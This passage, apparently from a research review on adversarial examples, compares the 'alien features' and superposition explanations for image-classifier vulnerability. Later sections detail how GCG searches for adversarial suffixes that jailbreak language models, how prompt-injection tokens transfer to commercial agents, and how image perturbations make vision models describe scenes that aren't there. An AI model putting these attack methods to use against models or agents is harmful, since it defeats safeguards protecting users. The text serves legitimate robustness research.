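Those last figures are less bad than they sound, because the two classifiers disagreed on every picture. Exactly one of them therefore always matched the person's answer, and the average for the four had to be 50%. The figures do show that none of the four was much closer to people than the others. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that the researchers had not used to make the pictures. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The gap is substantial, although the pictures were still chosen to make similar classifiers disagree.

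### Failures on ordinary pictures

Current models also misread images that contain no adversarial changes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

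The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. The 73% therefore applies to errors on questions selected for difficulty, and is weak evidence of how often models misread pictures in general. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, attributes 53% of 8,573 failures to perception. On tasks where at least five models failed, typically 80% of the failing models did so for the same reason.

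Neither test involved perturbations, and both mainly show models missing things that people can see, rather than using features that people don't. A weak image encoder might cause both problems, but miscounting mugs is not evidence that a model relies on patterns hidden from people.

### Real patterns or artefacts?

A pattern that means nothing to people could be an artefact even if it is predictive. Like the lens flare in Buckner's comparison, an artefact is produced when data are processed in a particular way. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* gives a second example. Buckner used to cycle through a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably brought on a migraine aura, a jagged blind spot that spreads across the field of vision. During that time the aura occurred nowhere else, so it perfectly predicted being in the forest. But it came from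 the way Buckner's brain responded to the flickering light and was not a feature of the forest.

Buckner's contrasting example is a bird whose feathers look uniformly dark to most people but have vivid markings visible to animals with an additional type of colour receptor. A network's features can fairly be called "alien" only if, like these markings, they are really there and people miss them. If the features are artefacts like the aura, people may be missing nothing in the photograph, except perhaps an ordinary cause such as flickering light. An artefact can also be explained by working out how the processing produces it, as photographers have done with lens flare.

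The distinction is not always sharp, because it depends partly on what the investigator wants to know. Buckner proposed some tests, including whether very different methods find the same feature and whether changing the feature has the expected effects in the world. Feather and colleagues' metamers look more like artefacts on the first test, because other networks often failed to recognise them. Veerabadran and colleagues' perturbations do better on that test, because two quite different network designs produced perturbations that influenced people in the expected direction. But these perturbations are also less alien, since people respond to them, however weakly.

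For some images, nearly all of the ten networks that Dujmović and colleagues tested chose the same label, but people did not. These images are the best candidates for containing real patterns that people miss. However, all ten were convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, so they may agree because they process images in similar ways.

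## The superposition theory of adversarial vulnerability

According to the superposition theory, networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks because of how they store patterns, rather than which patterns they use, as in the alien-features argument. On this theory, a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions, so small changes to many features can add up to a large false reading of another one.

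### More features than dimensions

Each layer of a network outputs a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the layer's number of dimensions. A "feature" here means a property that the network represents, such as a floppy ear in a photograph, which is a narrower definition than the one Ilyas and colleagues use. Interpretability researchers often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible outputs, and that the layer's output moves further along that direction when the feature is stronger.

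A layer with 20 dimensions has only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If it stores 100 features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, an open language model that chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using a list of 4,096 numbers.

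The simplest case stores two features in a single number, which rises with the strength of feature A and falls with the strength of feature B. One unit reads A by keeping the number if it is positive and replacing it with zero otherwise, an operation called ReLU. Another unit reads B by flipping the number's sign before applying ReLU. This works unless both features are present, when they partly cancel. If each appears independently in 1% of inputs, both appear in about 1 in 10,000. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, notes that without the cut-off at zero, no linear readout can recover more than half of the variation in each feature.

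*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists of made-up features. With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how rare they were. When every feature was always present, the network stored only the two most important ones. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

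### How interference becomes an attack

When directions overlap, a reading of one feature picks up part of the others. If feature i has strength a_i and a direction v_i of length 1, the reading for a target feature t is

a_t + Σ a_i (v_i · v_t), summed over every other feature i.

The term v_i · v_t is the overlap between two directions, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. The sum is the interference. A network can suppress it by subtracting a fixed amount, called a negative bias, before applying ReLU. This weakens true readings slightly but removes small false ones.

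Suppose fifty unrelated features each overlap the target by 0.1, and the bias subtracts 0.1. One of these features at its full strength of 1 adds 0.1 to the target's reading, which the bias cancels. Because the features are rare, several strong ones seldom appear together, so the network works well on ordinary inputs. An attacker can nudge all fifty by 0.05. Each nudge adds only 0.005 to the target's reading, but together they add 0.25. After the bias subtracts 0.1, the target's reading is 0.15, even though the target is absent.

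How much the overlap helps an attacker depends on how the attack is limited. If each feature may change by at most 0.05, an attacker without overlap to exploit can raise the target's reading by only 0.05, by changing the target itself. With the overlap, changing all 51 features raises it by 0.30, six times as much. If the limit applies to the total size of the change instead, the overlap increases the largest possible effect by only about 22%. A per-pixel limit resembles the first case, although an attacker can change an image's features only indirectly, through the pixels.

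In the earlier example of 10,000 weak inputs, many small effects also added up, but each input carried some information about the label. The fifty features here carry no information about the target and affect it only because of how the network stores them. More data would not necessarily help, because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the best solution for rare features still uses superposition even with unlimited training data.

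### Experiments in toy models

To test the connection, Elhage and colleagues attacked their small networks with perturbations of up to 10% of the average input's size. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because other theories explain such examples without it.

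In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis tested the connection between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions, using 100 features and 20 dimensions. They first trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability. With attacks like those of Elhage and colleagues, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. Making features rarer also changes the test inputs, but they argue that this should, if anything, make the networks with more superposition look less vulnerable.

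They then trained networks on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs. This adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In a pair of networks they examined closely, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference as the adversarially trained one. But the number of features did not fully explain vulnerability, which dipped when features formed opposite pairs. Adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are easier to attack than others.

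*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) repeats the adversarial-training result and finds that the trained networks dropped more features. These toy models became robust partly by representing less, which could help explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Removing superposition completely may mean losing even more features, since Elhage and colleagues managed it only by training against attacks as large as 80% of the input's size.

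### Predicting attacks and their transfer

Stevinson and colleagues used a task in which each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. This let them recompute the correct answer after an attack, and they counted the attack as successful only if the network's answer changed while the correct answer stayed the same. Their networks had to compress the evidence into fewer dimensions than there were classes.

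Let w_s and w_t be the directions from which the network reads the original class and the attacker's target class. For a perturbation of fixed total size, the change that most raises the target's score relative to the original's is proportional to

Eᵀ(w_t − w_s),

where E is the matrix that compresses the input, and its transpose Eᵀ turns a direction inside the network back into changes to the input. In the trained networks, this means that the evidence for each class changes in proportion to the overlap between that class's direction and w_t − w_s. An attack meant to turn class 2 into class 6 may therefore also alter the evidence for classes 1 and 4. The pattern looks arbitrary to someone who doesn't know how the network has arranged the classes.

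Attacks found by gradient search closely matched this prediction. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score about 0, they averaged 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for ninety classes in thirty dimensions. This is weaker evidence for superposition than it seems, because in a linear network the gradient points close to the predicted direction whether or not the classes overlap.

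The controls are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With two dimensions, increasing the number of classes from two to eight reduced accuracy under attack from 98.7% to 11.1%. However, as Shi and colleagues note, adding dimensions both removes the overlap between classes and increases the network's capacity.

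The theory also predicts that attacks should transfer between separately trained networks that have learned similar overlaps between directions. The best attack depends only on these overlaps, so rotating all the directions together leaves it unchanged.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this by varying which classes' features tended to appear together. Networks tend to store features at nearly right angles when they often appear together, because interference between them would then do the most harm. When each class's features appeared independently, their arrangement varied between training runs, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Transfer rose to 33% when the classes were linked in pairs, and to 98% when they were all linked in a ring, which forced nearly the same arrangement every time.

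Attacks may transfer between networks trained on similar data because those networks arrange the same ordinary features in similar ways. This explanation does not require imperceptible patterns.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network, so researchers must estimate superposition indirectly. One tool is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to reconstruct a layer's output from a small number of active features.

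Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of the image classifier ResNet-18 that had undergone different amounts of adversarial training. With the same number of active features allowed, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because heavily overlapping features should be harder to separate, and they could not think of another explanation. The outputs of robust networks may instead vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not their features overlap less. Shi and colleagues also caution that nobody has tested alternative explanations for this measure.

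The same paper reports that a strong attack increased the average number of active features in the network's last stage from 126 to 351. A weaker, single-step attack increased it only to 128. We would expect this if strong attacks work by activating many features at once.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used sparse autoencoders but measured something else. They calculated each feature's share p_i of the total activity and defined the number of effective features as

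F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

F is 100 if 100 features are equally active, and close to 1 if one feature accounts for nearly all the activity. The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. In toy models, where the correct value is known, the estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with that value.

Adversarial training lowered this count by up to 60% in tasks with ten classes but raised it to as much as double in tasks with two. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the count fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the deep ones. When the researchers narrowed the network to a quarter of its width, the rise in the deep layers disappeared. They suggest that networks become robust by adding features if they have spare capacity, and otherwise have to drop some.

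These results contradict the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. They are weaker evidence against the idea that interference causes vulnerability, because a network could use more features and still arrange them so that attackers gain less from the overlaps. The feature count is also inexact, because a sparse autoencoder can split one feature into several. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare networks, not to count features literally. Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, so the disagreement could come from the measure, the task or both.

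For their main image experiments, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which apply the basic design of modern language models to images. They inserted a narrow layer just before the final choice of class, which let them read the overlap between classes directly from the network's weights, without sparse autoencoders. An attack that changes the classification from truck to car also changes the scores for other classes, such as horse and ship. The researchers compared these side effects with the ones predicted from the overlaps. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 2/255.

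| Dimensions for ten classes | Average overlap between classes | Correlation between predicted and actual side effects | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The overlaps predicted the side effects well when the layer was crowded. The researchers saw the same trend without an artificially narrow layer. They increased weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, until the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6. The correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

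However, reducing the average overlap by about 80% hardly improved accuracy under attack. Of the images that each network normally classified correctly, about 20% were still classified correctly under attack with two dimensions and about 15% with ten. Stevinson and colleagues point out that accuracy on blurred or noisy images did improve with more dimensions, so vulnerability to attack is not just a lack of capacity. But the results under attack suggest that overlap in the final layer is not the main cause of vulnerability in these networks. Superposition in earlier layers might be, but this experiment did not measure it.

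The explanation of transfer may also apply less well to stronger classifiers. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 arranged the classes similarly from run to run, apparently because the same pairs of classes were hard to distinguish in every run. When training started from a network pretrained on more than 14 million images, accuracy was close to 100% and the arrangement differed randomly between runs.

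### Vulnerability without non-human features

A network can be vulnerable even if everything it represents is familiar to people, so vulnerability alone does not show that it uses non-human features. Suppose the fifty interfering features in the earlier example are things such as wheels, snow and brick walls, and the target is a dog. An attacker could add a trace of each to a photograph, too faint for people to notice, and the network would classify the photograph as a dog. Even a perturbation that looks meaningless when amplified might be a mixture of many recognisable patterns, so it is weaker evidence for non-human features than it seems.

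Superposition does not show that people would recognise a network's features, either. The features in toy models are just numbers with no meaning. Elhage and colleagues deliberately allowed for features that people might not understand, such as a chemical structure that a protein-folding model discovers, and a network could store those in superposition too.

Superposition alone also does not easily explain the next-class experiment, in which a network learned to classify real photographs from perturbations added to wrongly labelled ones. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, but they did not test this. In the toy models, networks tend to keep features that occur together from overlapping, so the features that interfere with "dog" should mostly be ones that rarely appear with dogs. A new network that learned to treat them as signs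 of a dog would do badly on real photographs.

A perturbation could also strengthen dog features directly, and a new network could learn from that, but this would be either Goh's leakage or the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues proposed, and neither depends on interference. The image classifiers make this less clear, because similar classes such as cats and dogs did overlap in them. Interference fits more easily with Nakkiran's bugs, which hardly transferred and from which a new network learned almost nothing about real images. We would expect both results if those attacks exploited an arrangement of features peculiar to one network.

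Stevinson and colleagues say their experiments show that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. Shi and colleagues consider it unresolved whether reducing overlap in a network of fixed capacity would make the network more robust without harming its performance. Adversarial training cannot settle this question because it changes much else about the network. Stevinson and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that interference also matters in frontier models, since larger models have more features to store as well as more dimensions.

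## Optimised text suffixes and their transfer between language models

In toy networks, attacks transferred when separately trained networks had arranged their features in similar ways. Similarly, if a suffix that is gibberish to people makes unrelated full-sized language models drop their refusals, those models may be responding to the same hidden patterns. The best-known evidence of such transfer dates from 2023, and most later tests have found much less of it.

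### How the search works

Zou and colleagues named their method Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). The search does not aim at a complete harmful answer, because many different answers would satisfy an attacker, and a suffix fitted to one of them would suit only one request. It aims at an opening that agrees to the request and restates it. If the tokens of that opening are y_1 to y_H, the search tries to minimise

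L = −Σ log p(y_i | request, suffix, y_1, …, y_(i−1)),

where the sum runs over the H tokens and p is the probability that the model gives each token after everything before it.

Suppose the opening has eight tokens, and a model that is about to refuse gives "Sure" a probability of 1 in 10,000 and each later token a probability of 0.9. The loss is about 10, and almost all of it comes from the first token. A suffix that raises the probability of "Sure" to 0.5 lowers the loss to about 1.4. Zou and colleagues found that a model that starts by agreeing usually goes on to answer. The opening restates the request because a suffix could otherwise get a "Sure" by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke.

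Because tokens can only be swapped whole, the attacker cannot simply follow the gradient as with pixels. Zou and colleagues used 20-token suffixes and open models with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, which allows 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, different suffixes. Even for a change to one token, there are 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 options, and the attacker has to run the model again to test each one.

GCG uses the gradient to shorten the list of possible token swaps. It represents each token as 32,000 numbers, with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The loss can still be computed when these numbers are fractions, so the attacker can calculate how a slight shift from the current token towards any other would change it. One gradient computation gives an estimate for all 640,000 swaps. The estimates are rough because a real swap replaces the token completely, so GCG uses them only to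 pick the 256 most promising tokens for each position. From these 5,120 swaps it draws 512 at random, runs the model on each resulting suffix and keeps the one with the lowest loss. After 500 steps, it has tested at most 256,000 suffixes.

AutoPrompt, an older method, is almost identical to GCG but picks one position at each step and tests swaps only there. With the same number of tests per step, AutoPrompt made Vicuna-7B produce an exact harmful string in 25% of cases, compared with 88% for GCG.

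The gradient itself may contribute little. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* tested attacks on AI agents and replaced the gradient's suggestions with random ones. The random version succeeded on Qwen3-4B about 33% of the time and the standard version about 25%. Most of the attack's success may come from testing many candidates and keeping the best.

A universal suffix is one that works on many requests. To find one, GCG adds up the losses for 25 requests, starting with a single request and adding the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones. To cover several models, it adds up their losses too. Adding gradients across models requires them to have the same vocabulary, so that each gradient entry refers to the same token in every model. Zou and colleagues used two sizes of Vicuna and, for one suffix, also two sizes of Guanaco, another open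 model. These four surrogates are closely related, since all are fine-tuned versions of Meta's LLaMA.

### The 2023 results

When GCG optimised a separate suffix for each request, Vicuna-7B attempted 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. A universal suffix optimised on 25 requests worked on 98 of 100 new ones. Llama-2-7B was harder to attack. Separate suffixes worked on 56% of requests, although a universal suffix worked on 84% of new ones.

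Zou and colleagues then tried suffixes from the Vicuna and Guanaco models on commercial models, using 388 new requests. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model complied with.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM-2 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
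| Suffix from Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 31.7 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 36.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 |
| Three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 14.4 | 38.4 | 1.3 |
| At least one of four suffixes works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 2.1 |

The last row contains the best-known figures, but there the attacker had up to four tries per request. The "up to 84%" in the paper's introduction is close to the GPT-3.5 result but far above the GPT-4 result. The PaLM-2 figures are also generous, because the researchers generated eight replies to each input and counted a success if any complied. Claude 2's low score may partly reflect a filter that seemed to screen requests before they reached the model.

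During the search on all four surrogates, transfer to other models rose at first and then fell, even though the loss on the surrogates did not go back up. Zou and colleagues saw this as a sign of overfitting. The later steps apparently exploited quirks of the surrogates, much as Nakkiran's image attacks exploited bugs in a single network.

### Counting successes

Many tests count an attack as successful if the reply contains no stock refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry". In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared this check with GPT-4o's judgement of whether each reply was actually harmful. They ran GCG directly on three open models, so no transfer was involved. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the success rate was 93.3% by the phrase check and 62.6% by GPT-4o's judgement. On Llama-3.2-1B, the rates were 68.7% and 39.9%.

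The phrase check did not work on the largest model, GPT-OSS-20B, because it writes out its reasoning and rarely uses the listed phrases. GPT-4o judged 4.0% of that model's replies to standard harmful requests to be harmful, and 12.3% of its replies to requests for harmful code. These results do not show how much a larger model helps, because the search ran for only 200 steps with 100 candidates per step, and the three models differ in more than size.

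Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models*, had already found a similar gap. On the open model Marcoroni-7B, the phrase check counted 95.4% of attacks with GCG suffixes as successful, while a judge model counted 49.6%. The phrase check can also undercount successes, because it treats a harmful answer with a disclaimer as a refusal. On Vicuna, it gave a success rate of 73.5%, slightly below the judge model's 76.9%.

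Some models comply with harmful requests even without an adversarial suffix. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, found that Vicuna-7B gave harmful replies to 8% of one standard set of such requests when no suffix was added. They therefore subtracted each model's rate of harmful replies without a suffix from its rate with one.

### Transfer since 2023

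Meade and colleagues computed new suffixes on three of the surrogate combinations from the 2023 paper and tried them on 13 open models. Some worked on Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B, but the average gain on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and Starling-7B-β was zero. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

Suffixes computed on Llama-2-7B did not work on Llama-2-13B, or the reverse. This is surprising for two sizes of the same model, but the suffixes had little effect to transfer. Those computed on Llama-2-13B raised that model's rate of harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on average. Meade and colleagues limited each search to 24 hours and said that suffixes that transfer to such models may still exist.

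The position of the optimised string in the prompt also affects whether an attack succeeds. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, used GCG to compute both suffixes and prefixes on five open models with about 7 billion parameters each, then tried every string before and after the request. On Vicuna, strings computed as prefixes succeeded 83% of the time in their original position and 99% of the time in at least one of the two positions. Counting success in either position made the largest difference for suffixes computed on Llama 2 and tried on Vicuna, raising the success rate from 24% to 73%. Testing only one position can therefore understate a model's vulnerability, although part of any increase comes from giving the attacker a second try.

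In the same tests, success depended more on the target than on the surrogate. Counting successes in either position, strings from the other four models worked 52% to 73% of the time on Vicuna, at most 5% on Qwen2.5 and at most 1% on Llama 2.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* gives the most direct evidence for recent commercial models. The researchers placed 15 gibberish tokens on each side of an instruction hidden in material an agent would read, such as an email. They used Qwen3-4B to compute one version of the tokens for a single task and another for many tasks at once, then tried both unchanged on seven other models.

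| Target | Success, tokens for one task | Success, tokens for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the surrogate) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% each | below 2% each |

The researchers tested transfer only with strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B at least once, so these figures are for selected cases. But they used a single small surrogate, and they note that computing the tokens on several models together might improve transfer between families. The attacks also had to make an agent carry out a specific action, such as sending an email to a particular address, which is harder than getting a chatbot to start answering.

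In the same study, readable attacks succeeded more often than gibberish. The researchers had GPT-5 write hidden instructions in ordinary language and revise them according to the target's responses. On Qwen3-4B, these succeeded about 45% of the time, compared with about 24% for gibberish. On GPT-5, they succeeded 4.5% to 4.7% of the time. The readable attacks had an advantage in this comparison because they could be adapted to GPT-5 and the gibberish could not.

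In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), an attacker model trained against GPT-5.6 Terra also wrote attacks that worked on the more robust GPT-5.6 Sol. It succeeded on the first attempt in 2.9% of cases and within ten attempts in 7.3%.

*SlotGCG* (2026) reports strong transfer of gibberish tokens from Vicuna-7B to several commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas some other recent tests found weak transfer. Its method also searches for the best places in the prompt to put the tokens.

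### What transfer reveals about the models

Transfer depends on how vulnerable the target model is, as well as on how similar it is to the source model. In Eddoubi and colleagues' tests, suffixes optimised on Llama 2 worked on Vicuna 73% of the time, but none optimised on Vicuna worked on Llama 2, even though the version of Vicuna tested was fine-tuned from Llama 2.

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar imbalance between two small models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. Suffixes optimised on Llama 3.2, which was harder to attack, worked on Qwen2.5 more often than the reverse.

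*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports the same pattern for attacks from a public competition to mislead AI agents. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on the much weaker Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. An attack that works on a well-defended model may transfer to a poorly defended one just because the second model is easier to attack. Frequent transfer to an easy target such as Vicuna is therefore weak evidence that two models share hidden features.

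Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers may have helped Zou and colleagues' suffixes transfer. To test this, they proposed training open models on the answers of other commercial models and checking whether transfer to those models improved. In their one relevant result, suffixes from LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs transferred better than the others they compared. That result was an average over several target models, so it does not show that transfer to Claude in particular improved.

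Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran a version of the proposed test on three pairs of open models from different families. In each pair, they trained a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers to 52,000 harmless requests, and included some of the student's own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. Afterwards, jailbreaks that worked on the student were more likely to work on the teacher, even though the training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

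This supports the explanation from shared training data but does not rule out shared non-human features. A student model may pick up such features from its teacher's answers, just as an image classifier can from another classifier's labels. Many of the jailbreaks were readable, such as role-play, so two models can share a weakness without responding to gibberish in the same way.

Angell and colleagues also measured how similarly 20 open models represent harmless requests, by comparing which requests are close together in each model's representations. Jailbreaks always transferred fairly well between models with very similar representations, and sometimes between models with dissimilar ones.

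*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relationship between model similarity and the transfer of GCG suffixes differed within and between model families. Greater similarity went with more transfer within a family (rank correlation 0.91), but with slightly less transfer between families (−0.34). If hidden features common to all language models explained transfer, we would expect a positive correlation in both cases. The strong correlation within families does not favour any one explanation, because related models usually have similar training data, designs and safety training.

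Wertheizer and colleagues also trained models to represent harmful requests differently from another model. On Mistral-7B, this cut the success rate of transferred suffixes from 36% to 1.1%. But the training also pushed the model towards refusing such requests, so the drop may not be due to the reduced similarity. When the researchers applied only the similarity-reducing part of the training, at full strength, attacks almost never worked, but the model's answers to harmless requests got worse.

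Suffixes do not always transfer between models that share training data. *Snare* (2026) fine-tuned an open model using a small set of added weights, and suffixes that had worked on the original no longer worked at all on the new version, even though both had the same original training. The paper is about defences, so ordinary fine-tuning might not have the same effect.

**Similar safety training.** Developers use broadly similar training to make models refuse harmful requests, and suffixes may transfer between models because they interfere with the result of that training. Ball and colleagues computed 10,000 suffixes on each of four models and tested which ones also worked on requests they had not been computed for. In most of the models, the best predictor of whether a suffix would work on another request was how far it moved the model's activations away from the refusal direction, a direction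 that tracks refusal and can cause it. Similarity in meaning between the requests had little effect. People understand refusing a harmful request, so a suffix that suppresses refusal need not exploit a concept that people lack. This does not explain why those particular tokens suppress it.

The method of safety training also seems to matter. Meade and colleagues found that models trained on preferences between answers were much harder to attack than models trained only to imitate good answers. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had received preference training. Although the new model gave harmful replies to only 0.2% of harmful requests on average, almost as few as the chat model, GCG broke it within a few steps. The chat model was slow and difficult to attack directly, and almost no suffixes transferred to it from 21 surrogates or combinations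 of surrogates.

Angell and colleagues increased transfer using only the teacher's answers to harmless requests, so similar safety training cannot fully explain transfer. Shared data and similar refusals may both contribute, but their effects are hard to separate in commercial models whose training is secret.

Some suffixes that look meaningless are partly readable. One that Zou and colleagues found included a fairly clear instruction to repeat the first sentence and add "Sure", which is close to the goal of the search. They had the impression that suffixes computed on more requests and models tended to be more readable, although some contained only loosely connected words about grammar and punctuation. One of the successful strings computed on Qwen3-4B contained a fragment about agreeing to send an email, which was what the attacker wanted the agent to do. Part of what transfers may be something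 people can recognise, as with image perturbations that contain faint outlines of the target.

The remaining gibberish does not clearly count as a useful non-robust feature either, because such strings rarely occur in ordinary text. To run the next-class experiment on text, researchers would train a new model on requests whose only clue to the label was an optimised suffix, then test whether it could tell harmful requests from harmless ones without a suffix.

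## Image perturbations that change what a model reports seeing

Altered images often work against the leading commercial models, while gibberish suffixes computed on open models now rarely do. Perturbations computed only on open image encoders have made models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI describe scenes that aren't there. This is some of the strongest evidence that adversarial examples transfer between separately built systems. It would also support the claim that models rely on features people don't use, if the closed models had little in common with the open encoders and the perturbations meant nothing to people.

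### How the attack works

Encoders represent pictures with similar content as lists of numbers that point in similar directions. The attacker takes an original photograph x and a target image t, such as a pizza and a herd of elephants, and looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

the average over i of cos(f_i(x + δ), f_i(t)), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε,

where f_i is the i-th open encoder. The cosine is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. At each step, the attacker shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the average, then trims any change larger than ε. After about 300 steps, the attacker gives the picture to the closed model and asks for a description.

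The target can also be text, because CLIP encodes pictures and captions in a comparable way. In *SGHA-Attack*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) generated several pictures from a target text, then altered an image so that its encodings at several layers of a CLIP encoder moved closer to those of both the text and the best-matching pictures.

Such attacks do not always transfer. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* reports that AttackVLM, an early method that uses one encoder at a time, succeeded at most 5% of the time on six recent commercial models. SGHA-Attack succeeded 1% to 4% of the time, but the researchers ran it without the generated pictures because Wang and colleagues had not released them.

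M-Attack does much better by using several encoders and matching random crops of the two images, so the perturbation has to work at many positions and sizes. But the encoders cut a picture into a fixed grid of square patches, so shifting a crop slightly changes the contents of every patch. As a result, two crops that overlapped by less than 80% gave almost unrelated gradients. Its successor, M-Attack-V2, fixes this by averaging the gradients from ten crops at each step and also matching the image to two pictures similar to the target. Its surrogates are four CLIP encoders with patches 14, 16 or 32 pixels wide.

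VISTA, the method behind the pizza example, also chooses where to alter the picture. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy covered parts of the original with grey squares in 40 different ways and gave a model three prompts about each version. One asked for a description, one asked whether the target was present, and one encouraged the model to see the target. VISTA put more of the perturbation in the regions that affected the answers most. For the prompts, they used either the open model Qwen3-VL or the closed model under attack, and using the closed model took 121 queries per image. In both cases, they computed the perturbation itself on open encoders.

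### What people notice

With a budget of 8/255, a mid-grey value of 128 can move between 120 and 136. The range is 112 to 144 with 16/255, and 96 to 160 with 32/255. Changes of 8/255 usually look like faint grain. At 16/255 they can show up as mottling in smooth areas such as sky, and at 32/255 they form a visible texture over the whole picture, though the original object remains obvious. Attacks tend to use most of the budget. In one VISTA image with a budget of 16/255, the changes clustered around 15 levels up or down.

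M-Attack-V2's developers showed people 25 altered and 25 untouched images and asked them to label each as perturbed or clean. At 16/255, participants labeled 42% of the altered images and 2% of the untouched ones as perturbed. At 8/255, they labeled 27.4% of the altered images and 6.9% of the untouched ones as perturbed. When they called an image perturbed, they were right about 95% of the time at 16/255 and about 80% at 8/255.

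The lower figure of about 30% comes from a second study, in which ten participants saw 40 images, each altered at 16/255 by one of four methods. They were told that exactly half were altered and had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed, so the average across methods had to be 50%. They picked 32% of the M-Attack-V2 images and 84% of those made by an older method, AnyAttack. This shows that M-Attack-V2's changes are relatively hard to notice, but it doesn't measure how often people would detect them.

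Neither study asked people what the perturbations looked like, so the results do not show whether people would find them meaningless.

### Results on commercial models

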